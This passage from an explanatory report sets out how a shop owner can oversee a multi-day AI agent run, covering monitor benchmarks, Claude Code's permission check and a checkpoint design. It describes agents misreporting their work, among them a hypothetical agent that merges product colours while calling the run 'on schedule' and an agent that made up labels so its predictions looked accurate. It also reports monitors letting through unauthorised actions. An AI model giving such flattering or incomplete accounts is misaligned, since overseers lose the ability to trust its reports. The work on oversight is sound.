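Only the crowd workers resembled the general public, and most of them reported some experience with AI models. The best results came from people who already knew how agents work.

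### Can a second model point out hidden choices?

Another model might suggest questions to users who don't know what to ask. Sun and colleagues tested this with AgentMonBench, the benchmark that includes their 100 programming sessions cut off just before a user objected. They had eight models read each record and pick the one decision that most needed the user's confirmation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average scores for matching the users' actual objections ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. When the researchers first grouped the record into requests, actions and responses, the scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.52.

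The models were told that every one of these records contained such a decision, but the shop owner's reviewer wouldn't have that information. The researchers therefore gave three of the models 50 sessions that warranted a warning and 50 that didn't. The last column below is based on the illustrative assumption that one stretch of work in ten contains a choice the owner should see.

| Reviewing model, using grouped records | Warned when it should | Warned when it shouldn't | Share of warnings worth reading |
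|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% | 18% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% | 27% |

With GLM-5.3, about three in four of the warnings an owner received would be unnecessary, and the owner would still miss nearly half of the important choices. With Luna, the owner would miss few important choices but would get a warning almost every time, and so would probably stop reading the warnings.

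Longer records made the task harder. When three of the models worked from the ungrouped record, they cited the right evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions and 42% of the longest. The longest sessions had a median length of about 86,000 tokens, which a three-day run would far exceed. Giving the reviewer more of the record probably wouldn't help much, because the model already had the evidence in every failure that the researchers examined in these sessions.

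The same models did better at comparing finished programs with written requirements. GLM-5.3 warned about 76% of the programs whose behavior the researchers had secretly changed and 12% of the sound ones. The programs and sessions differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a second model is more useful when the owner has written down what they want.

Five small case studies show what a useful warning looks like. In one, a coding agent reported that its connection to an online service had passed every check. With the review system switched on, the agent found that the checks had reused a stored answer without contacting the service, and it told the user. In another, with the review on, the agent asked before choosing a configuration which of two measures of success mattered more. Without the review, it chose one and explained the choice afterwards. The researchers ran each case only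 once with the review and once without.

A second model can also look for missing work. Zhao and colleagues had small models produce 15 files from a set of simulated patient records, while a larger model checked for gaps. One round of checking raised the share of work completed from 44% to 78% for one small model, and from 92% to 98% for the best one. The checking used no more than 1% of the tokens. However, the score counted only whether the files existed, not whether their contents were right.

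### Waiting, alerts and stops in current agents

An owner busy with customers needs to hear from the agent only when something happens. Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* describes SentinelStep, which makes an agent repeat a check at intervals until a condition holds, such as a reply arriving. It adjusts the interval and clears the record between checks to keep the context window from filling up. In simulated two-hour monitoring tasks, SentinelStep raised the success rate from 5.6% to 38.9%. The catalogue agent could use it to wait for a supplier's price list without paying for constant checking, but might well miss the list's arrival. The published test involved no human users.

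Products already offer ways to halt a run, including OpenAI's hard spending limits, Codex's token budgets and manual interruption. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another, an automatic permission check. A second model reviews potentially harmful actions, and if it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the run and prompts the user. In Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

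This check could stop an agent from deleting files that other people share. It wouldn't stop the catalogue agent from merging the mugs, because edits to files inside the project folder skip the second model. A spending limit wouldn't stop the merge either. These controls limit danger and cost, but the owner still has to find out whether the catalogue is right.

### A checkpoint for the shop owner

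The owner could combine these controls with a few checks of their own. Some evidence supports each part of the following design, but the design as a whole is a proposal.

*Tests agreed at the start*

Before the run, the owner writes an answer key listing the price, colours and dimensions of 25 products they know well. The key should include awkward cases, such as a mug that comes in blue and green, a lamp whose supplier uses inches and a bowl on sale. The agent never sees the key. The owner checks the agent's work against five of these products after a pilot of 100 products, another seven on each of the first two evenings and the last six at the end. At each check, they also load the file into a trial copy of the new shop.

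Choosing awkward products matters because small random samples can easily miss errors. If 10% of the catalogue were wrong, a random sample of seven would contain no errors 48% of the time (0.9⁷). In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people also found more defects when they tested a risk specific to the task than when they repeated general checks.

The key has to come from the owner because an agent's own tests can share its mistakes. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, 2026) asked 20 professionals to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data that didn't record who had left. Left to itself, the agent made up who had left, based on the same figures it then used for its predictions. The predictions therefore looked about 90% accurate or better but were meaningless. Eleven of the 15 participants who submitted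 a trained model had this flaw in their work.

*Money released in parts*

The owner sets a hard cap of $300 and releases $20 for the pilot, $80 for the rest of the first day and $100 for each of the other two days. They can do this by buying credit in those amounts with automatic top-ups turned off. This is a small version of the stage gates used in project management. Simonson and Staw's experiment supports setting the conditions beforehand.

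To keep the agent from doing all the easy products first, the owner could put the suppliers in random order and have it finish one before starting the next. The agent would still read each supplier's pages only once, and the early costs would be a fairer guide to the later ones.

*Results before narration*

The report begins with what the owner has checked and ends with the agent's account of its work. People in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies often accepted wrong answers because the process sounded reasonable, so the owner should see the results before the process. Anthropic similarly withholds the agent's messages from its automatic check, partly so that the agent's arguments can't lead it to a bad decision. The check did worse in tests when it was given those messages and the output of the agent's tools. No study has tested whether changing the order of a report helps people.

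*A short list of assumptions*

The agent lists up to five choices the owner didn't specify, with the number of products each affects. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study were best at spotting wrong answers when they had the summary that listed requirements and assumptions. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), which describes an agent whose steps users can inspect and redirect, similarly recommends drawing attention to uncertain or high-impact steps.

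The limit of five assumptions is arbitrary, but the false alarms in AgentMonBench are a reason to keep the list short. The agent may leave out the assumption that matters most, so the list can't replace the answer key.

*A range for the final cost*

The owner calculates a low and a high estimate from the cost of recent products rather than asking the agent for one number. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that an agent's stated confidence may mislead people and suggests testing estimates based on the agent's past performance instead. It leaves open how best to show uncertainty to non-experts, so a range is a reasonable but unproven format.

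*Conditions for stopping*

The owner decides in advance that the run will pause if any of these things happen:

- The released money runs out.
- The same import error survives three attempts to fix it.
- Two or more products in the evening's part of the answer key are wrong.
- The agent wants to email someone, buy something, delete original data or publish the catalogue.

People seem to want to approve irreversible actions in particular. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports that students who used a general-purpose agent wanted to approve its actions most when it handled an email (an average rating of 4.65) and least when it gave a recommendation (2.50). In the *Magentic-UI* study, people also wanted to approve payments, but half saw no need to approve adding an item to a basket.

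The other thresholds are judgement calls. Writing them in the agent's standing instructions would help keep them in context after compaction, but the agent could still ignore them. Withholding access to the email account, the saved card or the live shop is safer.

### The second evening's report

Suppose the first evening's check went well. By the second evening, the agent has written 2,700 products. The owner fills in most of the report from the trial shop, the answer key and the billing page, and the agent supplies the last two rows.

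| Catalogue run | Tuesday, 8 pm |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Release the last $100, correct the work first, or stop |
| Trial import | 2,400 products loaded; 300 failed with the message "weight missing" |
| Answer key | 5 of 7 products right. The mug and the tea towel are wrong: each should have several colours but shows only one |
| Not checked | Tax codes; most photographs |
| Money | $186 spent of the $200 released; hard cap $300 |
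| Likely final cost | $282–$346, before any corrections to colours |
| Stop conditions | Met: two wrong products in the answer key |
| Agent's assumptions | 1. Each design is one product, whatever its colours (310 products). 2. Suppliers' prices include tax (all products). 3. Missing weights can stay blank (300 products) |
| Agent's account | "2,700 of 4,000 products are complete. The catalogue is on schedule for Wednesday evening." |

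The answer key and the first assumption together show that the agent has been merging colours, and the third assumption explains why 300 products won't load. If the owner read only the last row and the bill, the run would seem to be going well, because the agent has written 67.5% of the products, slightly more than planned, for 62% of the money.

The agent still has to write 1,300 products and repair the 300 that failed, so the cost range depends on the cost per product. Each product cost 6 cents on Monday and 8 cents on Tuesday. The remaining 1,600 will cost $96 if the rate returns to 6 cents, or $160 if it rises to 10 cents. Separating the colours of 310 products at the same rates adds $19 to $31, bringing the final cost to about $301 to $377. Even the low estimate is now over the cap, although the range could be wrong if Wednesday's products are unusual.

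The owner doesn't release the last $100 yet. They tell the agent to keep colours separate, fill in the missing weights and redo 50 of the affected products, which should cost about $4. If those load properly and the colours are right, the owner can decide whether the remaining products are worth up to $77 more than planned. They could also finish only the products that sell.

The owner chose difficult products on purpose, so two wrong answers out of seven don't mean that two-sevenths of the catalogue is wrong. The owner also can't verify the tax codes alone. The owner may know what tax a lamp should carry, but would need an accountant or the shop software's own tax report to tell whether the file encodes it correctly.

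### What the checkpoint costs in attention

The user would need roughly an hour to write the answer key and the rules, 20 minutes to check the pilot, 25 minutes on each of the first two evenings and 20 minutes at the end. The total is about two and a half hours, worth $50 at the $20 an hour used earlier, or a sixth of the run's budget. Short checks during the day would add to it. The user would spend some of the time on false alarms, and a run that stops at midnight because it has run out of money would lose the rest of the night.

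No study has tested these parts together, and some could interfere with each other. Seeing passed tests might make the owner check the tax codes less carefully, much as the green ticks may have reassured people in the trace study. Writing an answer key may be too tedious for someone who is using an agent to save time. The specification that helped people spot wrong answers also took them longer to use than the other summaries.

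Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Participants who delegated more of the work finished more of it in 30 minutes but were more likely to submit something invalid. Those who stayed more involved finished less but understood the result better. The checkpoint slows the work a little on three evenings, but it gives the owner a better chance of finding the merged mugs while 1,300 products are still unwritten.
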